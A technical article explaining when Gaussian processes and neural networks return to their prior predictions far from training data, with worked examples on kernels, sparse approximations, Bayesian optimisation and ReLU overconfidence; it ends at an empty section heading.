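# Returning to the prior far from data in Gaussian processes and neural networks

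## What it means for a prediction to return to the prior

Some statistical models revert to the prior, meaning that at inputs far from all the data, their predictions return to what they were before the models were fitted to any data. The mathematics of Gaussian processes, a standard tool for fitting smooth curves and surfaces, can guarantee this property. Ordinary neural networks generally lack it, and researchers have tried many ways to add it because engineers would like a network's confidence to drop when its input is unfamiliar.

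Suppose a mining company has gold readings from eight boreholes in one valley, and its geologist needs to estimate the grade at a spot forty kilometres away. The readings are a good guide halfway between two boreholes, but almost useless forty kilometres out, at least if grades that far apart are nearly unrelated. A sensible estimate there is the one the geologist would have made before any drilling, which is the usual grade for that sort of rock, with all the spread such rock normally shows. A straight line fitted to the eight readings behaves differently. If the grade happens to rise towards the east, the line keeps rising, and forty kilometres east it may predict a higher grade than that of any mine in the world.

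### Predictions with a spread

The geologist's estimate is more useful as a probability distribution than as one number. Its mean is the central guess, and its variance measures the spread around that guess. The distribution before seeing the data is the prior, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give the posterior. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) illustrates this step in its chapter *Regression* as drawing many functions at random from the prior and discarding those that do not match the observations. Near the data, the remaining functions have similar values, so the spread is small. Far from the data, they can differ as much as the original functions did, but only if a function's values at the data carry no information about its values far away, which depends on the prior.

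Some of the spread in a prediction comes from ignorance and some from chance. Epistemic uncertainty is the part due to missing data or knowledge, which more boreholes would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcomes themselves: two assays of the same rock differ a little, and drilling elsewhere does nothing about that. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write the total as a sum. With $\theta$ for the unknown parameters of the model, $\mathcal D$ for the data and $y_*$ for the outcome at a new input $x_*$,

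$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_{\theta\mid\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid\mathcal D}\big(\mathbb E[y_*\mid x_*,\theta]\big).$$

The first term is the average noise, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement among the parameter settings still consistent with the data, which is epistemic uncertainty. The division between the two depends partly on the model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die, whose roll is random in a model that leaves out the details of the throw but predictable in one that includes them.

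Prior reversion concerns the epistemic term. Including constant noise does not change the limit, but it makes predictions seem closer to the prior than they are. For example, if the data have reduced the epistemic variance from 1 to 0.1 and the noise variance is 4, the total variance has fallen only from 5 to 4.1. The ratio of 0.82 could be mistaken for a near-complete return to the prior, even though the epistemic variance has not returned at all.

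A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Two ingredients fix it: a mean function, and a kernel, which gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The usual textbook kernel, the squared exponential, depends only on how far apart the inputs are:

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

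Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance and $\ell$ is the length scale, which sets how far apart two inputs must be before their values are nearly uncorrelated.

Gramacy's textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* fits a Gaussian process to eight equally spaced readings from one period of a sine wave, using a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1, and the kernel $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is distance. This kernel gives values one unit apart a correlation of about 0.37, and values four units apart a correlation of about $10^{-7}$. The error bars narrow at each reading and widen between readings. Outside the range of the readings, the mean levels off towards 0 and the variance rises towards its maximum of 1.

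A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on a collection of examples. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead of one fixed setting, so it has a prior and a posterior, as a GP does. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that the usual training losses calibrate a network's uncertainty only on inputs like the training ones. Nothing controls its uncertainty on other inputs unless training includes examples of them.

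### The two conditions

Write $m_0(x)$ and $v_0(x)$ for a model's mean and variance at input $x$ before the data, and $m_{\mathcal D}(x)$ and $v_{\mathcal D}(x)$ for the same quantities afterwards. The model reverts to its prior if, as $x$ moves away from every data point,

$$m_{\mathcal D}(x)-m_0(x)\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{v_{\mathcal D}(x)}{v_0(x)}\to 1.$$

Suppose a Gaussian process with the kernel from the sine-wave example is given a single noise-free reading, 2 above the prior mean. One unit away from the reading, the posterior mean is 0.74 above the prior mean, and the ratio of posterior to prior variance is 0.86. Two units away, the posterior mean is 0.04 above the prior mean, and the variance ratio is 0.9997.

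The condition on variance is a ratio because the difference between the prior and posterior variances can go to zero even if the posterior has not returned to the prior. D'Angelo and Henning analyse one model where this can happen, the radial basis function network, in which each unit responds only near its own centre. If the prior scatters those centres in a bell curve around the origin, and the network has no constant offset, hardly any unit responds far from the origin, so the prior variance shrinks to zero there. The posterior variance shrinks with it, so the difference goes to zero whatever the data were. Returning to the prior also need not make this network's predictions uncertain far from the origin, since under its prior, the output there is almost certainly zero.

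The definition also doesn't require the prior to be accurate. In *How to understand GP extrapolation shape*, a thread on the Julia programming language forum, a user fits a GP to 30 values of the logarithm at inputs between 1 and 2, then extends the curve to 5. The true logarithm keeps rising, to about 1.6, but the fitted curve turns down after 2 and flattens out at 0. When the user asks why, the answer is that the software assumes a prior mean of zero unless the user supplies one.

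Bayesian updating, even when done correctly, does not by itself guarantee the two conditions. D'Angelo and Henning give a thought experiment with only two candidate functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Before the data, either could be true, so the prior variance is positive everywhere. Observations in a bounded region then rule out $h$. Because only $g$ remains, the model is certain of the value at every input, however far from the data.

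### What prior reversion is not

Returning to the prior is most often confused with having a variance that grows away from the data. Researchers call a model distance-aware when its uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. The Bayesian version of the geologist's straight line is distance-aware once the input is well past the data, because, as Rasmussen and Williams note, its uncertainty increases with the size of the input. Let $f(x)=wx$, with a prior on the slope $w$ of mean 0 and variance 1, noise of variance 1, and observations at $x=1$, 2 and 2. The posterior variance of the slope is $1/(1+1+4+4)=1/10$, so the posterior variance of $f(x)$ is $x^2/10$, while its prior variance is $x^2$. At $x=100$ the posterior variance is 1,000, but this is still one tenth of the prior variance, as it is at every other distance. The posterior mean follows the fitted slope, moving further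 from the prior mean of 0 as the distance grows. The model therefore fails both conditions for returning to the prior, even though its uncertainty grows without limit.

In classification, where a model outputs a probability for each possible label, a flat prediction (10% for each of ten labels, say) is a return to the prior only if the prior treated the labels alike, though people often assume it always is. If doctors know beforehand that one patient in a hundred has a disease, the prior prediction is 1% against 99%, and a model that outputs 50–50 on a strange scan has moved far from it. A flat prediction also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. A coin that has come up heads in half of ten thousand tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed both get 50–50, but further tosses would noticeably shift the estimate only for the second. D'Angelo and Henning point out that entropy, the usual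 measure of how flat a prediction is, combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and so cannot distinguish an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one.

The average of the training labels is harder to distinguish from a prior, because both can be a flat line. Unlike a prior, the average is calculated from the training data. Predicting it everywhere is a standard baseline, and Rasmussen and Williams scale their error scores so that this baseline scores about 1. It is the optimal constant solution for squared error, meaning that no other prediction that ignores the input has a smaller squared error on the training set. Large networks show some tendency towards such a constant on unfamiliar inputs. In the forum user's example, the logarithms average about 0.39, but the curve went to 0 rather than to that average.

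Ordinary practice blurs the difference between a prior mean and one estimated from the data. In an example with data from a robot arm, Rasmussen and Williams shift the outputs so that the training set averages zero. A zero-mean GP on the shifted outputs then returns to the training average in the original units. Geologists use a form of GP prediction called kriging, which Cressie (1990), in *The origins of kriging*, equates with optimal linear prediction in which the unknown mean is estimated from the data.

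A Bayesian can do something similar by giving the overall level its own prior. Suppose the level and the local variation around it each have prior variance 1, so that $v_0=2$ everywhere. Readings over a wide enough area determine the level closely, but they carry no information about local variation far away. Far from the data, the posterior mean therefore equals the estimated level, and the posterior variance is about 1, half the prior variance. By the two conditions, this model does not return to its prior, though it may well do what a geologist wants.

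### How far is far

Saying that a point is "away from the data" requires a way to measure distance. For boreholes, metres are a reasonable start. The robot-arm problem has 21 inputs, the positions, velocities and accelerations of seven joints, which have no common unit. Rasmussen and Williams rescale every input to unit variance and then fit a separate length scale to each, so a step that is large along one input can be negligible along another. The length scale matters just as much with a single input. When they fit data generated by a GP with length scale 1 using a length scale of 0.3, the error bars grow rapidly as soon as the curve leaves a data point.

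Even on a map, the distance between two places may not be enough to determine how strongly they depend on each other. *Geostatistical Analysis of Spatial Data* (1991), a National Research Council chapter by Cressie, covers cases in which the dependence also varies with direction, because the underlying physical process develops differently along different directions. Sometimes a linear transformation of the coordinates, which in effect stretches the map, corrects for this. Photographs have no ready-made measure of distance like this. Shifting a picture by a few pixels can make it very different from the original, pixel by pixel, even though both show the same thing.

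Engineers more often frame the problem in terms of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are improbable or impossible under the distribution the training data came from. D'Angelo and Henning use this as a working definition, but they write that no universal mathematical definition exists, and that without one there is no foundation for guaranteeing that a detector works. In practice, each detection method implicitly uses its own definition.

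An input can also be improbable under the training distribution without being far from the data. If the training data form two tight clusters, a point midway between them is improbable, yet a GP with a long length scale will be confident there. Prior reversion describes predictions in the limit of infinite distance from the data, so it doesn't determine the prediction at any finite distance.

Distance from the training data also does not reveal every change. Haußmann and colleagues classify doubt about whether a model still applies under conditions different from those of its training as epistemic, and miscalibration is one of their examples. If an instrument drifts so that the same inputs now go with different outcomes, the inputs are still close to the old ones, so even a model that reverts perfectly to the prior far from its data will be as confident as before.

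### Where the idea comes from

Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer, noticed around 1950 that blocks of ore that miners had picked for their high sample grades were poorer, on average, than their samples. He corrected for this by giving a weight $\lambda$ to the average of a block's own samples and the remaining $1-\lambda$ to the average of the whole orebody. This resembles prior reversion because it pulls a local estimate towards a general expectation, although here that expectation was a data average. Georges Matheron in France extended the method by giving each sample its own weight, and named it kriging after Krige. The National Research Council chapter credits a Soviet meteorologist, L. S. Gandin, with a nearly identical framework, published independently in 1963.

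Rasmussen and Williams trace the basic theory of Gaussian process prediction to Wiener and Kolmogorov in the 1940s, with relevant work by the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele as early as 1880. Geostatisticians mostly applied it in two or three dimensions. In 1978, O'Hagan set out the general theory for regression and applied it to several one-dimensional problems. In 1989, Sacks and colleagues used it to approximate slow computer simulations.

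Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, noted that a prior over a neural network's weights "lacks any direct meaning", since what matters is the prior over functions that it implies. He showed that under a suitably scaled Gaussian prior on the output weights, the implied prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. A GP's user directly specifies the mean and variance to which predictions should return, whereas a network's user usually has at most a prior over weights and must first work out what it implies about functions.

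Neal's thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, was published as a book in 1996. Around the same time, Williams and Rasmussen proposed in *Gaussian Processes for Regression* to put the prior directly on functions instead of on a network's weights. Once the kernel's parameters are fixed, the Bayesian calculation is then exact and reduces to matrix operations. They published a textbook ten years later.

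## Why Gaussian processes return to the prior, and when they do not

Gaussian process regression comes down to two formulas, and they show how a prediction gets back to the prior. Take $n$ readings $\mathbf y$ with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let the matrix $K$ hold the prior covariances between the function's values at the data points, and let the vector $k_*$ hold the prior covariances between its value at a new input $x_*$ and its values at those points. With $\mathbf m_0$ for the prior means at the data points, the posterior mean and variance are

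$$m_{\mathcal D}(x_*)=m_0(x_*)+k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mathbf m_0),$$

$$v_{\mathcal D}(x_*)=v_0(x_*)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

This is the epistemic variance. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2008) add $\sigma^2$ to it to predict the next noisy measurement.

Each formula is the prior value plus or minus a correction. The matrix in the middle depends only on the data points, and the readings are fixed, so only $k_*$ changes as the new input $x_*$ moves. If every entry of $k_*$ goes to zero, both corrections go to zero.

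The noise gives an explicit bound. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of $K+\sigma^2I$ is at least $\sigma^2$, and its inverse can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most $1/\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$0\le v_0(x_*)-v_{\mathcal D}(x_*)\le\frac{\lVert k_*\rVert^2}{\sigma^2},\qquad |m_{\mathcal D}(x_*)-m_0(x_*)|\le\frac{\lVert k_*\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf y-\mathbf m_0\rVert}{\sigma^2}.$$

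A stationary kernel has the same prior variance everywhere, so when the difference between the posterior and prior variance goes to zero, their ratio goes to 1.

An example with a single reading can be checked by hand. The reading is $y=2$ at $x=0$ with noise variance 0.1, and the process has prior mean 0 and a squared exponential kernel with variance 1 and length scale 1. At distance $d$ from the reading, the only entry of $k_*$ is $e^{-d^2/2}$, so the posterior mean is $2e^{-d^2/2}/1.1$ and the posterior variance is $1-e^{-d^2}/1.1$.

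| Distance from the reading | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.9999 |

The variance returns to the prior sooner than the mean because its correction contains $k_*$ twice. At distance 2, the variance is already 98% of its prior value, while the mean is still 14% of its value at the reading.

### How far away is far enough

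With more data, an input has to be further away before the bound guarantees anything, because $k_*$ has more entries. If all $n$ points are at least $d$ away, a squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1 gives $\lVert k_*\rVert^2\le n\,e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$. The reduction in variance is then below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ whenever

$$d\ge\ell\sqrt{\ln\frac{n}{\sigma^2\varepsilon}}.$$

For 10,000 points, a noise variance of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.01, this distance is about 4.3 length scales. It is 3.0 for one point and 4.8 for a million, so it grows very slowly with the number of points.

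The guarantee for the mean starts further from the data. If the 10,000 readings are typically one unit from the prior mean, $\lVert\mathbf y-\mathbf m_0\rVert$ is about 100, and the bound guarantees that the posterior mean is within 0.01 of the prior mean only beyond about 6.1 length scales. Both figures are worst cases, which allow for every data point being at exactly the minimum distance and for the readings combining in the most unfavourable way.

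If the readings have no noise, $\sigma^2$ is zero and these bounds are useless. Cai, Chow and Xi (2024), in *Posterior Covariance Structures in Gaussian Processes*, prove a replacement for the squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1. If every reading is at least $d$ away, then

$$v_{\mathcal D}(x_*)\ge 1-\sqrt n\;\Gamma\,e^{-d^2/2\ell^2},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the greatest length that the vector $K^{-1}k_*$ reaches at any input. For readings many length scales apart, $\Gamma$ is close to 1. For readings close together it can be enormous, because two exact readings side by side amount to a measurement of the slope as well as the height. With two readings 0.01 length scales apart, $\Gamma$ is about 86, and the bound guarantees nothing within 3.1 length scales. The actual variance is much better behaved. Three length scales from the pair it is 0.9988, against 0.9999 for a single exact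 reading.

### Kernels that decay and kernels that don't

The derivation used the Gaussian form of the model only to get the two formulas. The posterior returned to the prior because the kernel decayed, and many valid kernels do not decay.

*Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (Ambrogioni, 2023) gives an informal proof that, for a stationary kernel, the posterior mean returns to the prior mean if the kernel's absolute value has a finite integral. The kernel must also be continuous, as the standard ones are. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, one centred on each data point. The weights are fixed and each copy dies away with distance, so the sum does too. A finite integral is sufficient but not necessary, since a kernel that falls off like one over the square root of distance has an infinite integral, and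 a GP with that kernel still returns to its prior.

The return can also be extremely slow. The kernel $1/(1+d^2/2\ell^2)$, a member of the rational quadratic family, is almost identical to the squared exponential at short distances. But for the same 10,000 readings, noise and tolerance, the bound guarantees the return of the variance only beyond about 141 length scales, compared with 4.3 for the squared exponential.

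Periodic kernels are stationary, but their predictions never settle back to the prior. Suppose the kernel is $k=\exp(-2\sin^2(\pi d/p))$, where $p$ is the period, and the data are the same reading of 2 at the origin. At every whole number of periods from the reading, the covariance with it is the same as at distance zero, so the mean is 1.82 and the variance 0.09, even a million periods away. Halfway between these points, the mean is 0.25 and the variance 0.98. The predictions oscillate between these values forever, which may be useful for modelling tides. If the pattern is likely to drift, multiplying the periodic kernel by a squared exponential makes the covariance decay with distance.

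The linear kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$ gives the Bayesian straight line described earlier. With the reading of 2 at $x=1$, the noise variance still 0.1 and the prior variance of the slope still 1, the slope has posterior mean 1.82 and posterior standard deviation 0.30. At input $x$, the posterior mean is $1.82x$ and the posterior standard deviation is $0.30|x|$, so the mean is 6.0 posterior standard deviations from the prior mean at every nonzero $x$. Here $k_*$ grows with $x$ instead of vanishing. Infinitely wide ReLU networks have kernels that grow in a similar way.

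Brownian motion, the path of a particle under random jostling, comes in between. For a path that starts at 0, the prior covariance between times $s$ and $t$ is the smaller of the two. If the reading of 2 is at time 1, every later time has a covariance of 1 with it, so the posterior mean stays at 1.82 from then on. The posterior variance is $t-0.91$ and the prior variance is $t$, so at time 100 their ratio is 0.991. Brownian motion therefore meets the condition on the variance but not the one on the mean.

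### Added constants and estimated means

Putting a prior on the function's overall level, as discussed earlier, adds a constant $c$, the variance of that prior, to a decaying kernel. Every entry of $k_*$ far from the data is then $c$ instead of zero. With $c=1$ and the single reading of 2, the mean far from the data is 0.95 and the variance is 1.52, compared with a prior variance of 2.

Many users go further and estimate the level entirely from the data, as geologists do in kriging. Ambrogioni gets the formulas by letting $c$ go to infinity. Write $\Sigma$ for $K+\sigma^2I$ without the constant, and $\mathbf 1$ for a vector of ones. Far from the data,

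$$m_{\mathcal D}\to\hat m=\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf y}{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},\qquad v_{\mathcal D}\to\sigma_f^2+\frac{1}{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

The estimate $\hat m$ is a weighted average of the readings. Tightly clustered readings each get less weight because they provide largely the same information. The second term of the variance is the remaining uncertainty about the level. For the single reading, the distant mean is 2 and the distant variance is 2.1. The prior variance was infinite, so there is no ratio to compare with 1.

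Letting $c$ go to infinity also allows functions that proper stationary kernels cannot produce. Ambrogioni replaces the decaying kernel with minus the distance, $-|t-t'|$. With an infinite constant added, this describes Brownian motion without a starting point, though it is not a valid covariance on its own. Beyond the last reading, the posterior mean stays near that reading's value and the variance grows without limit. He also builds smoother versions, which behave like the squared exponential at short range.

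He tested them on the share prices of 40 companies from the S&P 500 index, using the first 100 days to forecast later ones. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was between 3.9 and 10.3 for his three kernels and between 74 and 76 for three standard ones. The large gap is unsurprising, since he chose share prices as a case where nobody expects a return to a fixed mean. Results were closer on 36 general regression datasets, where one of his kernels scored best on 29% and the exponential kernel $e^{-d/\ell}$, a standard kernel that reverts, scored best on 26%.

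### Classification

A GP classifier puts the GP on a hidden function $f$ and turns its value into a probability, for instance with the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$. The labels are not observations of $f$ with Gaussian noise, so the two formulas no longer give the exact posterior. But given the hidden values at the data points, the hidden value at a new input is still Gaussian, and its mean and variance differ from the prior's only through terms that contain $k_*$. As $k_*$ goes to zero, the distribution of the hidden value therefore returns to the prior, whatever the labels were.

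Averaging over that prior gives a distant class probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_f^2}}\right).$$

With the usual prior mean of zero, this probability is exactly one half. For its prediction to return to the 1% base rate in the earlier disease example, a classifier with a prior variance of 1 needs a prior mean of $m_0=-3.29$.

With a non-decaying kernel, the classifier can be badly overconfident. If the hidden function had the posterior from the linear-kernel example, the probability of the positive class would rise above 0.999999999 as $x$ grew, based on a single reading at $x=1$.

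### When the length scale is wrong

All the distances so far are in length scales, and in practice someone has to estimate the length scale from the same data. The standard method picks the value that makes the readings most probable under the prior, by maximising the log marginal likelihood (shown here for a prior mean of zero):

$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbf y^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y-\tfrac12\ln\lvert K+\sigma^2I\rvert-\tfrac n2\ln 2\pi.$$

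The first term favours kernels that fit the readings, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything.

A wrong length scale changes how far from the data the model returns to its prior, but not the limit itself. In the table above, the variance three units from the reading is 0.9999. If the true length scale is 1 and the estimate is 3, the model gives a variance of 0.67 and a mean of 1.10 there, a confident prediction that the reading barely supports. If the estimate is 1/3, the model is back at its prior by distance 1 and loses information the reading could have provided about nearby points.

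The tendency to revert to the prior can distort the estimate of the length scale. Ambrogioni fitted a GP with a squared exponential kernel to 25 noisy readings of a function with a fast wave on top of a slower trend. A length scale short enough for the wave would have pulled the curve back to zero in every gap between readings, so the fitting procedure did not find the correct length scale.

Models with a separate length scale for each input can fail in a more worrying way. If an input varied in the data without visible effect, the fit can give it a very long length scale. Suppose a pump's temperature ranged from 15 to 25 degrees during data collection without affecting the flow, and the fit assigned it a length scale of 1,000 degrees. If the pump then overheats to 90 degrees with its other inputs unchanged, the model's variance hardly changes, because the model returns to its prior only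 thousands of degrees away. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, note that maximum likelihood can produce such long length scales, and that even points at the edge of the search space then have low variance.

Fitting also makes it less clear what "the prior" refers to. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, remark that in a strict Bayesian treatment the covariance function should not depend on the data. But the prior variance that a fitted GP returns to usually does depend on the data, because fitting estimates $\sigma_f^2$ along with the length scale.

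### Many inputs

With many input dimensions, a GP can return to its prior almost everywhere, even among its data points. The average squared distance between two random points in a unit cube of $D$ dimensions is $D/6$, so a typical distance grows like $\sqrt D$. With a length scale of 0.5, two points at that distance have a correlation of 0.72 in one dimension and about 0.0003 in 24.

Hvarfner and colleagues measured the effect by spreading points evenly through the cube and comparing a squared exponential kernel of length scale 0.5 with one that treats all points as independent. In 18 dimensions, the two became visibly different only after about 3,000 points, and in 24 dimensions, 5,000 points were not enough. A model that treats points as almost independent fully meets the definition of prior reversion but is nearly useless for prediction.

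Their interest was in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the maximum of an expensive function by fitting a GP to the values so far and using it to choose the next input to try. A common rule picks the input with the largest expected improvement on the best value yet. Many researchers had assumed that in high dimensions this rule wastes its queries on the uncertain edges of the search space. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that when the readings are effectively independent, it stays close to the best point found so far. The correlation $\rho$ between that point and the next query satisfies

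$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}\;\ge\;\frac{y_{\max}-m_0}{\sigma_f},$$

provided the best value $y_{\max}$ is above the prior mean and the new point correlates with at most one reading. If the best value is one prior standard deviation above the mean, $\rho$ is at least 0.54, which for a squared exponential kernel means a step of at most 1.1 length scales. When everywhere else looks like the prior, a small step from a known good point has the better odds.

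Their remedy is to put a prior on the length scale that grows in proportion to $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. They report that this one change lets standard Bayesian optimisation clearly outperform specialised methods on multiple real-world tasks. The change assumes that the function varies more slowly along each input when there are more inputs. The longer length scales also make prior reversion rarer. If the length scale were $0.5\sqrt D$, opposite corners of the cube would be exactly two length scales apart for any $D$, so no point in the search space could be far from the data in the sense of the bound above.

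*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the fitting procedure. GPyTorch, a widely used GP library, starts its search for the length scale at $\ln 2$, about 0.69. In 1,000 dimensions, a squared exponential kernel with that length scale gives two typical points a correlation of about $10^{-75}$. The correlation is still negligible at a slightly longer length scale, so the gradient of the likelihood is almost zero. The paper calculates that 500 gradient updates would then move the length scale by at most about 0.00006. In a test on simulated data with a true length scale of 0.5 and 1,000 inputs, maximum likelihood left the length scale at its starting value. When a prior on the length scale was added, the estimate settled after ten readings between the value the prior favoured and the true one. A GP may therefore revert to its prior everywhere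 more because of the optimiser's starting value than because of the data.

The scaled prior still performs well as a baseline. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation, calls it "arguably, the simplest solution so far" and describes its success as striking because the rest of the algorithm has barely changed since the field began.

### Approximations that lose the property

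The exact formulas need a matrix inversion whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings. In 2005 Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen put the practical limit at a few thousand readings. The usual workaround is to replace the GP with a weighted sum of a limited number of fixed functions, but the variance can then shrink far from the data instead of growing.

The best-known case is the relevance vector machine, which *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001) introduced as a Bayesian counterpart to the support vector machine. It usually places a bump-shaped function on each training input, gives each function a random weight, and discards most of them during fitting. Consider a version with a single bump, $f(x)=w\,e^{-x^2/2}$, where $w$ has prior variance 1, and the same reading of 2 at the origin. Its posterior means at distances 0, 1, 2 and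 3 are identical to those in the table, but its variances are 0.09, 0.03, 0.002 and 0.00001. Far from the data, the GP's variance returns to 1, while this model predicts a value near zero with almost no uncertainty. As in the radial basis function network described earlier, the prior variance shrinks too, and the ratio of posterior to prior variance is 0.09 at every distance.

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, attribute this to the prior. Because the model has bumps only at the training inputs, its prior implies that the function is flat far from them. A GP with a squared exponential kernel is the same kind of model with infinitely many bumps, spread evenly over the whole line, so the function can vary everywhere.

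Their repair adds one more bump at prediction time, centred on the new input, with a prior variance equal to the variance of the training outputs. They set that variance by hand because maximising the likelihood would usually remove the new bump far from the data, where it doesn't improve the fit. On the Boston house-price data, the repair improved the average negative log density from 0.469 to 0.408, while a full GP scored 0.219. The corresponding scores on simulated robot-arm data were −1.22, −1.33 and −1.74. The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so these scores provide little evidence about distant inputs. They show that most of the gap to the full GP had another cause, which the researchers suspect is the sparsity itself. The repaired model also needs the whole training set for each prediction, and the researchers don't recommend it for practical use.

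Basis functions that grow with distance do not fix the problem. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela tried $\log(1+\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2)$ and still got error bars that were too narrow away from the data. A model with $M$ weights has only $M$ degrees of freedom, and once the readings have fixed the weights, no uncertainty remains about the function at any input.

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela expect the fault to be subtler in classification. Far from the data, the hidden function of a relevance vector machine goes to zero with no variance, so the class probability goes to one half. A GP classifier without this fault gives the same probability there if its prior mean is zero.

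Sums of cosines with random frequencies, another common substitute for a stationary kernel, fail differently. At a distant point, the average of 1,000 such cosines typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, where the true kernel would be zero, and at some very large distances it returns close to 1. The prior variance is right everywhere, but the model has only 2,000 weights, two per frequency. Enough precise readings determine them all, and the posterior variance is then small at every input, even far from the data.

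Other approximations keep the property with little extra computation. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen compare several that summarise the data through the function's values at a few chosen places, called inducing inputs. The "subset of regressors" method treats every other value as an exact function of those few, so its variance shrinks towards zero far from the inducing inputs, as the relevance vector machine's does far from the data. The related "deterministic training conditional" makes that simplification only for the training points and gives a new point its full prior variance. The two methods have the same predictive mean, but the second's variance returns to the prior variance as the new input moves away from the inducing inputs.

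Later work mostly adopted a method that Michalis Titsias published in 2009. Secondmind's company blog post *Sparse GPs* describes it as approximating the posterior without changing the model. The method keeps the exact prior relation between the inducing values and the value at a new input, so it too returns to the prior. In all the methods that return to the prior, though, the return depends on distance from the inducing inputs, so it also happens in regions with plenty of data but no inducing input nearby.

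## What is proved about ordinary neural networks far from data

A Gaussian process returns to its prior when its kernel decays with distance. An ordinary neural network has no kernel to inspect, but a ReLU network's architecture alone determines much of its behavior far from the data.

At any input, each unit of a ReLU network is either on, passing the unit's own input along unchanged, or off, giving zero. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a linear function of the network's input plus a constant. The units therefore divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one such formula in each.

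Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot re-enter a region it has left. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, a single linear formula gives every prediction along the ray.

### Why a ReLU classifier becomes certain

A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the higher-scoring one depends only on the gap $g$ between the scores:

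$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

In the last region each score changes linearly with distance, so the gap between the scores does too. If the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, starting from zero, the classifier's confidence is 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20, although there is no training data at either place.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that along almost every ray from the origin, the probability a ReLU network assigns to some class tends to 1. The theorem holds for any number of classes and covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with average or max pooling. It also covers the "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

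The theorem requires weights for which no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in any region. A small network with a single input $x$ breaks this condition if one class has the score $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$ and the other has a score of zero. Beyond $x=1$ the gap between the scores stays at 1, so the confidence stays at 73%. Hein and colleagues consider such a coincidence hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and they know of no way to enforce it during training. The exceptions to "almost every" are rays along which the scores of the two leading classes happen to rise at the same rate, such as a ray that runs along the boundary between them.

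The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a ray leaves the set of possible images after a finite distance, perhaps before the network has become confident. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result therefore doesn't apply directly to images. Evidence that networks are overconfident on images has to come from experiments.

Adjusting the scores afterwards does not help. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides every score by a constant. Dividing by 10 in the example would only move the point where confidence reaches 99.3% from distance 10 to distance 100. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would still accept these distant inputs.

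Other architectures can avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network with one bump per training input gives nearly equal probabilities to all $K$ classes far from the data. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training input satisfies

$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{\alpha}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how fast the bumps $e^{-\gamma r^2}$ fall off and $\alpha$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=10$, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.2.

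Regression has no softmax, so the prediction follows the last linear formula. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) credits Xu and colleagues with a proof that trained ReLU networks become linear along every direction from the origin. Such a network gets most nonlinear functions wrong far from the data, but it can get a linear one right if its training data are diverse enough. Unless the prediction's slope matches that of the prior mean, the prediction moves away from the prior without limit.

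### Ensembles and other uncertainty scores

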